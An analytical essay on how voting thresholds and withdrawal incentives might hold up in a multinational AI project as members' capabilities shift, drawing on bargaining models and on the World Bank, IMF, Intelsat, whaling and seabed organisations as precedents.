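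Deployment creates a further difficulty. In the voting model, a single refusal leaves things as they are, so the fallback is cautious. But without enforcement, a member with its own copy of an AI model can release it alone, and a halt requires all ten members to agree. In effect the project would have a deployment threshold of D = 1 and a pause threshold of P = 10, almost the reverse of what its founders wrote down.

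### The outside option

A member's outside option is what it can expect if it leaves the project and acts alone. Let *S* be its expected payoff per round if it stays, and *O* its expected payoff per round outside. It has no reason to leave if

*S* ≥ *O*

This is the participation condition. A member that has just lost a vote faces a harder test. If defying the decision would gain it *L* at once and cost it its membership, it obeys only if

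*L* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (*S* − *O*)

A government can therefore prefer staying in the project to leaving it and still defy a particular vote. In the example with P = 3 and independent views, *S* is 0.129 and *O* is zero. If one member's outside option rises to 0.05, the smallest δ at which that member obeys rises from 0.89 to 0.93.

Maggi and Morelli expect that stronger members, which have less to lose from a break-up, may need a veto before they will comply. In an AI project, a pause would then require the leader's consent as well as two other votes. The leader would obey every pause, but only because it could block any it opposed, and its training runs may be the ones that worry the others most.

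### When D = 8 is no longer enough for the leader

A growing lead can make an acceptable threshold unacceptable even if nobody's view of the dangers changes. Suppose one of the ten members leads in AI and favours every release. Each of its nine partners independently has a 70% chance of favouring a release, and each has a harm ratio of 3. A wanted release is worth 100 to any member, so a partner loses 300 from an unwanted one. P changes with D so that they still add up to eleven.

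| Deployment threshold | Chance that a release passes | Leader's expected payoff | Average partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 8 | 46% | 46 | 16 |
| D = 7 | 73% | 73 | 7 |
| D = 6 | 90% | 90 | −7 |

If the leader left the project, it could release everything it built, but its models would be worth less without its partners' chips, engineers and money. If they would be worth 30% as much, its outside option is 30 and it accepts D = 8. If its lead grows until they would be worth 60% as much, it does better alone than under D = 8 but better still under D = 7, so it will stay only if the others renegotiate. At 80% it would demand D = 6.

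Whether the partners give in depends on what they expect to happen if the leader leaves. If they would get nothing, they would accept D = 7 but refuse D = 6. But suppose the leader would release every model it built, and these releases would affect the partners just as the project's own do. The average partner would then get −20, so even D = 6 would be better. The fear of bad releases that made the partners want a high threshold also makes the leader's threat to leave more effective.

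The partners would do better to pay the leader than to lower the threshold. With an outside option of 60, the leader needs about 14 more to stay when D = 8, or about 1.5 from each partner. Cutting D to 7 would leave each partner about 9 worse off. Maggi and Morelli likewise find that payments make majority decisions easier to sustain, but they note that members may refuse to pay and that a member that favours a decision may vote against it to collect compensation.

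### Promises that a future leader cannot make

A deal with a rising member also has to hold after the next shift in capabilities. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) develops an explanation that James Fearon set out in 1995. Because war destroys lives and resources, two states can always find a division of what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one of them is growing stronger and can't commit to respecting that division later.

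According to Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, bargaining must fail if one side's outside option is about to grow by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is the total value of cooperating minus what the two sides could get separately.

Suppose that cooperation between a leader and a laggard is worth 100, counting both the present and the future. Today the leader could get 45 alone and the laggard 40, so the surplus is 15. If the leader's outside option is about to rise to 65, it will later refuse any deal that gives it less. Even if the leader hands over everything available today, the laggard can't count on more than 35 in total. The laggard can get 40 by acting now, so it does, although this destroys value the two could have shared. If the leader's outside option were going to rise to only 55, the laggard could expect up to 45 and would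 stay.

In Powell's models, "acting" usually means fighting or staging a coup. A laggard in an AI project might instead withdraw its chips while its partners still needed them, or start its own programme before it fell too far behind. It might do either even if it liked the current terms, because it didn't expect them to last, though the move would look like impatience or bad faith.

Powell acknowledges that the condition requires a very large shift, and that a state falling behind can often limit the shift by spending more on its own strength. This may be harder with AI. Patell and Guest note that a small lead could compound into a much larger one, which would leave whoever is behind little time to respond.

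Concessions can also cause the next shift in power. Powell finds the same mechanism when states bargain over something that affects their future power, as they did over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. If the partners keep a leader in the project by giving it more chips or more votes, they strengthen its position for its next demands. Giving it money is safer, as long as it doesn't spend the money on chips.

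A leader could try to reassure its partners by ensuring that it would lose something valuable if it broke its promises, though the power shift problem would make this hard. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to exploit its position. They think reassurance becomes easier if rivals are unsure that an AI lead would be decisive, or expect to catch up eventually.

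### Plan A and the surplus from cooperating

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario known as Plan A, describes a deal that two rivals might keep without trusting each other. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

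The ceiling rises only if both countries agree, so D is in effect two out of two. Other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in exchange for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

Astral Codex Ten argues that advanced AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. Under Powell's condition, a larger surplus lets a deal survive a larger shift in power, but the growth that creates the surplus could also cause such a shift. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, an initial tie would become a ninefold American advantage after ten years. In the scenario, the two countries try to prevent this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

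Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can establish whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as relative power changes. This is right about open withdrawal, because audits make secret training less attractive but don't reduce what a member could gain by leaving publicly. Supporters of the plan also worry that members will leave. Astral Codex Ten says the collapse of the deal is the biggest risk of moving too slowly, and that the two countries should get what they need from it within a decade or two.

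### How long a pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to work out when a pause like Plan A's would stop being worth keeping. The paper models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI while continuing safety research. The countries don't vote, but each can monitor the other and resume development if it catches the other cheating.

The follower starts six months behind. At first it gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. The flow of ideas shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that began to cheat after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the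 less time the leader has to respond to cheating, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from cheating without a response. Monitoring must satisfy two conditions:

- To deter cheating, the expected number of detections within the response time must be at least ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)), or 0.383. This corresponds to a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time.
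- To keep both countries in the agreement, monitoring must cost no more than the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed price, this pays for at most 0.056 expected detections a month.

Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a minimum response time of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but neither would be willing to pay for it. The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

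| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader would have 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

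Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. The figure for cheaper monitoring reflects a limit of the model, because a member that started cheating at month 31.8 could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended.

These dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's own example, and Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The follower's time to respond to a cheating leader is fixed at 12 months. If it also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation might end at month 12.4. Even when cooperation can be sustained, the two countries may still race because each expects the other to advance.

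Gan's definition of success is also debatable because it counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive gain. In the same model, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out the full 36 months would still reach top-expert AI first. The calculation therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it against its rival.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than the dates. If computing power keeps growing, a pause can become harder to sustain each month even if no member changes its mind and no votes change hands. In a project with D = 8 and P = 3, three members could keep a pause formally in force after others had begun to ignore it. Gan suggests tightening detection standards over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

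A wider lead gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. But if it also improves the leader's prospects in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. Gan's model doesn't connect these effects, so it can't show which is stronger.

### A leader with an 80% chance of winning

A leader might refuse to join at all if it expected to win a race. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider agreements based on AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what a chip had done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. They give cooperation a value of 1, winning a race a value of *W*, and either losing or a catastrophe a value of 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the leader's chance of winning otherwise, the leader prefers the agreement when

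*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

With Aarne and Petrie's suggested values of *W* = 1.5 for winning and *d* = 10% for the risk of catastrophe, the leader joins if its chance of winning is below 74%. At an 80% chance, these values make racing worth 1.08 times as much as cooperating, so the leader wouldn't join. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could still make sense at 80% given plausible values, and it would if the leader put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or valued winning at less than about 1.39. The laggard could also persuade the leader to join by offering concessions that made cooperation worth 8% more to it.

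If the leader values winning at 2, it joins only if it sees a risk above 37.5%. At *W* = 1.5, a risk above one third would make it join however sure it was of winning. (The paper gives this limit as 1/*W*, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*.) These figures probably overstate the appeal of joining, because they are calculated as if defeat by a rival were no better than a catastrophe for everyone. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI.

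### Raising the cost of leaving

Founders can also try to make leaving more expensive. In the example in which the leader gets 46 under D = 8 and 60 outside, suppose that it would have to pay a one-off penalty of *K* to leave. It stays if

*K* ≥ (60 − 46)/(1 − δ)

The penalty must be about 140 with δ = 0.9, which is more than the value of a wanted release, and about twice that with δ = 0.95. Patient members are more obedient while the project is better than their outside option, but more willing to accept the penalty for leaving once the outside option is better. Founders should therefore prefer measures that reduce the outside option in every round. Cutting it from 60 to 45 would keep the leader in, however patient the leader was.

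Control over the supply of chips could have this effect. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, most of them in the United States, China, Taiwan and other places under strong American or Chinese influence. A member without its own chip industry would lose its source of new chips if it left a project that controlled the supply. The United States and China would be much harder to cut off, and they are the members most likely to lead. An embargo would also take time to work, because a departing member's existing chips would still run. If an embargo would hurt the partners more than the leader, the leader could ignore the threat, because the partners might be unwilling to enforce it.

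Rules built into the hardware could affect existing chips too. In one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie discuss, several states hold approval keys, and a chip's permissions expire unless the required states sign an update. A state that left could find its chips locked or limited to basic uses. But any state whose signature was essential could also shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Letting a smaller group extend the old rules would reduce that danger but make it easier for a few states to avoid a stricter update. The controls would also increase the advantage of a state that found a way around them, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

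The Forethought draft proposes dividing control of the model weights, so that a founder that left could not run the joint models unless enough of the others cooperated. This would not affect the chips, and the founder could still take its engineers and use what they had learned to train a replacement. The safeguard would weaken as the departing founder became able to build models closer in capability to the joint ones.

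### Notice periods

A notice period requires a member to announce its departure some time before it leaves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes four months' notice for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model. Members could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. The agreement would initially last five years and include China and the NATO countries.

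The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and begins to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore chooses four months, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months' notice, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

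A leader that leaves to escape a vote is a greater risk to a joint project, and a four-month notice period is probably too short to guard against it. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A leader with that advantage could give notice, obey the rules for four months, and still be ahead when it left.

A longer notice period doesn't always keep the leader in. If the leader gets 46 per round inside and expects 60 outside, it would rather have 46 during the notice period and 60 afterwards than 46 forever. Notice deters the leader only if its lead may disappear before the period ends, or if it wants to leave because of one urgent decision. A two-year notice period would outlast a seven-month lead that wasn't growing, and would prevent a member from leaving in time to avoid a pause of a few months.

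Two years' notice would also leave members unable to respond to the outside competitor Finke has in mind. Founders could deal with both problems by requiring long notice unless an outside country approached the frontier, in which case short notice would be allowed. They would need to agree in advance on what counted as approaching it, and to state that a departing member must obey any pause until its notice expired.

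Members can also use notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tool. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. The United States and some other members still don't accept that withdrawal as valid, but North Korea hasn't returned. A leading member of an AI project could give notice whenever it wanted a lower deployment threshold, then cancel the notice once the others agreed.

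## Four organisations whose members reopened the voting rules

No joint AI project has been through a capability shift, but governments in older organisations have had to decide whether to keep their voting rules after power or opinion shifted. Members reopened the rules at the World Bank, the satellite organisation Intelsat, the International Whaling Commission and the International Seabed Authority. The four organisations differ in how hard the rules were to amend and how well an unhappy member could do on its own.

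### The World Bank and the IMF

The World Bank lends to governments for development, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Both date from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, and both weight votes mainly by members' financial stakes. *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990) reports that the United States began with about 35% of the votes at the Bank and 33% at the IMF. By 1990 its share had fallen to 17.22% at the Bank and 19.1% at the IMF.

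Amending the World Bank's founding treaty originally required three-fifths of the members, with four-fifths of the votes, so a single member needed more than 20% of the votes to block an amendment. With 17.22%, the United States would have lost its veto under that rule, but it kept it because the members had since raised the threshold. Article VIII of the *IBRD Articles of Agreement* now requires three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, so a member with more than 15% can block an amendment.

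The Bank sent the amendment to the US government in February 1987, and Congress authorised its US governor to accept it that December, as the US Code's *Additional amendments to Articles of Agreement* (2020) records. According to the World Bank's *Articles of Agreement*, the amendment took effect on 16 February 1989, one of only three times members have amended the treaty.

Because the old rule governed this vote too, members with at least 80% of the votes had to accept the higher threshold. Even if the United States still held 20%, other members with at least 60% of the votes had to agree to preserve a veto that only the United States would have. Part of the explanation is probably that when the Bank raises capital, every shareholder has the right to buy enough new shares to keep its proportion. As Vestergaard and Wade point out, this lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its own vote.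 Other members could gain votes at American expense only if the United States let them, and it could ask for something in return.

The IMF offers clearer evidence of such a bargain. In 1977 the United States agreed to let its quota, the financial stake that determines most of a member's votes, fall below 20% to make room for oil exporters. Gianaris reports that it did so only after other delegations had agreed to require an 85% majority for all "political" decisions, about thirty types in total. The United States could therefore still block these decisions with a smaller share of the votes.

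This had been the American aim from the start. Harry Dexter White, who led the American planning for the IMF, proposed 80% majorities for many decisions. He also proposed capping any member's votes at 25%, probably to soften objections, but a member at the cap could still have blocked any decision that needed 80%. The British negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, saw the purpose and argued for simple majorities, but the conference adopted special majorities in some areas.

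The United States has since used the same technique again. A later section of the US Code (2020) authorises the American governor of the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's private-sector arm, to agree to raise the majority needed for capital increases from 80% to 85%. The section also covers two increases in the corporation's capital.

Other members also gained from the higher threshold, because smaller coalitions can now block amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* puts Japan's capital share at 7.25%, China's at 6.05% and Germany's at 4.3%. Votes differ slightly from capital shares, but these three together could probably stop an amendment today, which they could not have done under the old rule. The change disadvantaged members who wanted further amendments, because they now needed five more percentage points of support.

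The United States now has only 15.98% of the Bank's votes. It would lose its veto if its share fell by another percentage point, unless it first persuaded the other members to raise the threshold again. It can refuse to let its share be diluted until they agree.

Some parts of the Bank's treaty are harder still to change. Ordinary amendments need 85% of the votes, but every member must accept any change to the right to withdraw, the right to buy a proportionate share of new capital, or the limit on members' liability. Something close to a unanimity rule therefore protects a member's share of the votes. A similar safeguard would stop a majority in an AI project from stripping the minority of its votes, but the Bank's experience suggests a drawback. Vestergaard and Wade blame the share-buying right for entrenching the Bank's resistance to change, and describe its voting reforms as small adjustments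 that often eroded within years. After a capital increase agreed in 2018, China was due to have 5.71% of the votes against Japan's 6.83%. The Congressional Research Service's *2018 World Bank Capital Increase Proposal* judged the Chinese figure well below China's share of the world economy.

Voting weights can also change unintentionally. At both institutions, each member originally received 250 basic votes regardless of size, plus one for each $100,000 of its stake. As the stakes grew, basic votes became a smaller share of the total, and the poorest members lost influence without any vote on the change. The Asian Development Bank avoided this by fixing basic votes at 20% of all votes. The World Bank did not fix its percentage until 2012, when it set it at 5.55%.

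### An IMF reform that one member can hold up

The IMF's current quota reform shows the 85% rule in operation. On 15 December 2023 its governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which would leave the quotas' relative sizes unchanged. The increase takes effect only after members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). They included China, Japan, Germany, Russia and Iran, but not the United States.

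The remaining members cannot make up the difference. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* gives the American quota as 17.42%, which leaves 82.58% for everyone else. The reform also requires lenders holding 90% of a separate IMF credit line to agree to reduce it. Thirty-eight of the forty lenders had consented by the same date, but they held only 83.9% of it.

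A simple majority of the IMF's board can extend the deadline, so the reform's supporters can keep the proposal open indefinitely, even though they can't pass it. The board moved the deadline from November 2025 to May 2026, and then to 15 November 2026, the second time through *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In April the head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase within the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). In October, a month before the deadline, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF already had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

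The United States can block the reform by failing to approve it, and that failure can come from a legislature that took no part in the negotiations. Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* notes that Congress took more than five years to approve an earlier reform that the IMF's governors had already passed. If a joint AI project required amendments to be ratified domestically, a leader's government could sincerely support a change to D or P and still fail to get it ratified.

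### Intelsat: a promised renegotiation

Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in satellites and rockets, and its representative, the company Comsat, received 61% of the votes. Western European members had a combined 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had a combined 8.5%. Later members could together take up to 17% of the votes, which would shrink existing members' shares in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

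Under the interim agreement, a proposal on an important matter needed votes equal to the largest member's share plus 12.5 points, or 73.5% at the start. The other members together held only 39%, so no such proposal could pass without Comsat, the American member. But Comsat also needed at least some European support, because the three non-European partners could supply only 8.5 points.

For some decisions, that protection lasted only 60 days. If the committee had not decided by then, the extra requirement dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia could provide together. A united Europe could therefore delay such a decision but not prevent it. An AI project could use the same rule to stop a minority from holding up a release indefinitely, but a temporary veto would do little to reassure members who feared an irreversible accident.

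The members had agreed from the outset to replace these rules. The interim agreement called for a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, followed by a conference, with the aim of having a new treaty in force a year later. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted until May 1971. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
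|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61%, and never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| What an important decision needed | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 after 60 days in some cases | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors |
| Could the United States decide alone? | No | No |
| Could the United States block alone? | Yes | No |

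The second route in the permanent rules matters more than the cap, because with only a two-thirds threshold, a member with 40% could still have blocked any proposal. The second route let a proposal pass with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes, so a member at the cap needed three allies to block it. The agreement also distributed any votes above the cap equally among the other governors. Discarding those votes would have weakened the cap.

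The members' promise to renegotiate set a date and prevented the United States from calling the subject premature. But although the promise is the usual explanation for this outcome, on its own it gave the United States little reason to concede anything. The interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so a deadlock would have preserved the American majority. The United States could also block a new agreement, which needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the interim quotas, because it held more than half of those quotas.

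The United States could therefore have blocked the loss of its own veto, but it agreed to give the veto up. The conference offered it some compensation, including a further period in which Comsat would manage the system. The United States also wanted a single global network, which depended on other countries continuing to use it. Europe's alternatives were improving, though slowly. France and Germany agreed in 1967 to build their own communications satellite, Symphonie, but they eventually launched it on an American rocket and had to accept limits on its commercial use. The promise probably worked because the United States still wanted its partners' business when the date arrived.

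Intelsat's satellites were worth more to the United States when other countries owned ground stations and sent calls through them. A member close to building AI that could replace most human labour, however, might need its partners far less at the end of an interim period than at the beginning. Forethought uses Intelsat as its model for an AI project and copies the promise of permanent arrangements to follow interim ones, but that promise is safest when the leader's advantage is expected to shrink.

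### The whaling moratorium

Members of the International Whaling Commission disagreed over a pause in commercial whaling. Each member has one vote. Under the 1946 whaling convention, most decisions need a simple majority, but changing catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The motion needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had switched sides.

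Starting the whaling pause and ending it require the same majority. Before 1982, just over a quarter of the votes could keep whaling legal, but the vote that year made a ban the status quo, and the same share has since been able to keep it in place. In the terms used for an AI project, D and P are both three-quarters, so whichever side wins first is well protected.

The reversal in 1982 came after opinion in several countries had turned against whaling and countries with no whaling industry had joined. No member's technical lead caused it. Supporters and opponents of whaling both kept recruiting countries, and by June 2006 the two sides were almost equal. That month the members declared, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so the declaration had no effect on catches.

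The threshold mattered much less in September 2018, when Japan tried to change the rules. Its proposal would have created a committee for sustainable whaling and allowed some catch limits. It also called for a conference to amend the convention so that a simple majority could set catch limits the new committee had recommended by consensus. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Three-quarters of the 68 votes cast would have been 51 and a simple majority 35, so Japan would have lost under either rule.

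Even a win would not have been enough to change the voting rule. The convention has no procedure for amending its own articles. The members had changed them once, through a 1956 protocol that took effect only after every party ratified it. A country opposed to whaling could have refused to ratify an easier voting rule, so in practice an amendment needed close to unanimous support.

Japan announced its withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission on 26 December 2018. Under the whaling convention, notice given by 1 January takes effect on 30 June, and Japanese ships resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a member's participation condition failing. Japan had lost hope that the rules would change, which made staying worth less to it even though it had not become stronger.

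Japan confined its commercial hunt to its own waters and gave up whaling in the Antarctic, where it had continued to take whales under research permits. The remaining members kept the moratorium but lost their say over catches off Japan. Opponents of whaling might reasonably consider this a good exchange, because the Antarctic hunt had been one of their main grievances. A similar exchange would be much worse with AI, since a member that withdrew from a pause and trained a dangerous model at home could harm everyone else.

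Members could also avoid the moratorium without leaving the commission. A member that objects to a new catch limit within 90 days is exempt from it, and Norway has used its objection to continue commercial whaling. The exemption helped to keep Norway in the commission, but it also meant that the pause never covered every whaling country. In an AI project, a similar right would mean that the pause threshold did not bind the members most likely to need it.

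### The seabed: new rules before the old ones took effect

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A Council of 36 members, with one vote each, makes its main decisions. Under the original text, important questions required a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. The text would also have required mining companies to share technology and accept limits on production.

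The original text also required the members to hold a conference to review the whole system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If they could not agree within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. These would bind every member, including any that had voted against them, once three-quarters had ratified them.

The United States refused to sign, and its objections included the voting rules and the prospect of amendments it had not approved. Most other industrial countries also declined to ratify. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, almost all of them from developing countries. The authority was about to open without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine.

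Amending the mining rules in the ordinary way would have been slow, because the convention required consensus in the Council, approval by the full assembly, and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties. The negotiators instead wrote a second treaty before the first took effect. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Where the two texts conflict, the 1994 agreement prevails. Any state that has joined the convention since then has had to accept both.

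The agreement divided much of the Council into chambers. Major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and major exporters each have a chamber of four seats, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form a fourth chamber. If the members can't reach consensus, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. When all 36 members vote, the two-thirds rule alone would require 13 opponents to block a proposal, but three are enough if they belong to the same chamber of four.

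For mining applications, the agreement also reversed the default. If the authority's legal and technical commission recommends a plan, the Council approves it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four large investors can therefore save a recommended plan that the other 34 members want to reject. If the Council does nothing, the plan is normally approved after 60 days.

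An AI project with that rule would release any model its technical committee recommended unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of every group of members, rejected it. Its founders could still describe the requirement as a strict two-thirds majority. In the seabed case, industrial countries bargained over both the number of votes and what would happen if a vote failed.

They also got rid of the review clause. The promise of renegotiation had made Intelsat's unequal deal easier for weaker members to accept, but the promised review of seabed mining helped keep stronger states away. The leader could veto the result at Intelsat, whereas the seabed convention could have bound it to rules it had rejected. Founders of an AI project who schedule a review therefore have to decide whether its outcome would bind a member that voted no, and they might lose members either way.

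In the 1994 agreement, developing countries gave up production limits, compulsory technology transfer and some of their voting power, and in return most industrial countries joined. The conditions for the agreement to take effect partly protected developing countries from conceding this for nothing. At least 40 states had to accept it, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed exploration, five of them developed. But the United States did not have to be one of the seven. It signed in 1994, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and the United States did not use the seat that the agreement had in effect reserved for it among the major consumers.

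On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including beyond national waters, under a 1980 American law. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine in the Pacific. The United States had kept this outside option in domestic law for 45 years and turned to it when it wanted the minerals enough. Its partners had rewritten the rules largely to persuade it to join, and they could not take the concessions back.

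### Which effect of the shift was at work

The four cases differ mainly in whether members' preferences, their voting weights or their outside options moved.

| Organisation | Main effect | Did the amendment rule hold? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Weights: the American share fell | Yes, and members used it to raise the threshold | Members seeking later reforms |
| Intelsat | Outside options: partners were slowly becoming less dependent | Yes, with a planned replacement that the leader could veto | The United States, which lost its veto |
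| Whaling Commission | Preferences: most members turned against whaling | Yes, and Japan left | Japan, and members that wanted a say over its catches |
| Seabed Authority | Outside options: industrial states stayed away | No, because negotiators wrote a second treaty | Developing countries |

In the two cases where the leading state gave something up by agreement, it was still a member of the organisation and could veto the terms. The United States gave up votes in exchange for a higher threshold at the World Bank and the IMF, and accepted a cap at Intelsat in a treaty that could not have taken effect without US agreement. Its veto let it choose which concession to make.

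The cases give less support to the idea that a strict amendment rule keeps an arrangement intact. Nobody repealed the whaling moratorium, but it stopped applying to Japan. The seabed rules were formally among the hardest to amend, yet they changed before the authority began operating. In both cases, strict rules made formal amendment unattractive, and whether the arrangement survived then depended on how much the members needed one another.

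The political scientist Phillip Lipscy gives an explanation of this kind in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), comparing international institutions to firms in a market. An institution must adjust quickly to shifts in power if its members have good alternatives, because otherwise they will leave. When it faces little competition, unhappy members have nowhere else to go, and those who benefit from the old distribution of influence can keep it.

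Lipscy tests this on the IMF and the World Bank, which have similar rules and almost the same members. Many governments, regional banks and private organisations finance development, so a country dissatisfied with the Bank can put its money elsewhere. Few bodies could replace the IMF in a financial crisis, when a lender must provide a lot of money at once and be strong enough to impose unpopular conditions. Lipscy therefore expects the Bank to adjust faster than the IMF.

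The 1990 figures fit this explanation. By then the United States had lost about half of its original share at the Bank and about 42% of its original share at the IMF. The difference has since almost disappeared, and the United States now has 15.98% of the votes at the Bank and 16.49% at the IMF. China's share of IMF quotas (6.4%) is even slightly larger than its share of the Bank's capital (6.05%). Competition may have made the Bank move earlier but not further, and each shareholder's right to refuse dilution would help explain why it stopped.

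Among the other organisations, the theory fits the seabed case well, because industrial states could mine under their own laws and the voting rules were changed. It fits Intelsat less well. Few countries could build a satellite in the 1960s and fewer could launch one, so there was little competition, but the members still redistributed the votes within nine years. A promised renegotiation may have created some of the pressure that competition creates elsewhere. The theory correctly predicts pressure on the whaling commission, because Japan could hunt in its own waters without anyone's help. But enough members preferred losing Japan to loosening the rules, so Japan left instead of securing a reform.

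Frontier AI is a difficult case for this theory because members' outside options are so unequal. A member with its own chips and engineers may have an excellent alternative to a joint project, while most others have none. Competition would then push the project to adjust to its leading member, with little reason to adjust to anyone else. At the World Bank, by contrast, rising powers could take their money to other lenders. This difference makes the seabed agreement the more worrying precedent for AI.

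### How far four chosen cases can be trusted

All four organisations were chosen because their members reopened the rules, so they can't be used to estimate how often members leave voting rules alone after a capability shift. There may be many bodies in which power shifted and nobody proposed an amendment. A proper test would start with a large sample of organisations, record the shifts in power among their members, and count how many changed their rules and how many did not. Lipscy's comparison comes closer to this than a collection of famous disputes does, but it covers only two similar institutions.

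In each case several things also changed at once. Opinion on whaling shifted while new countries were joining. The seabed negotiations took place as the Cold War ended and commercial mining came to seem further off than it had in the 1970s, which made the original rules easier to give up. Because each organisation has only one history, there is no way to test what would have happened without the promise to renegotiate or with a different amendment threshold.

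Recorded votes are a poor guide to how thresholds affect decisions, because members often settle matters before a vote. Gianaris counts only 30 formal votes at the IMF from its founding to mid-1971, 25 of them before 1954. The chairman of its board usually judges the sense of the meeting instead. When the IMF considered a $1.1 billion loan to South Africa in 1983, the African representatives opposed it but abstained, because the United States, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia had already declared their support. A high threshold may therefore have shaped many proposals that never came to a vote, and voting records would not show this.

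None of the four organisations combined a high threshold for going ahead with a low one for stopping. The whaling commission required a three-quarters majority for both, and the seabed agreement made it easier to approve a recommended mine than to refuse one. The cases can show how voting weights and amendment rules work under strain, but not whether thresholds that favour stopping would last.

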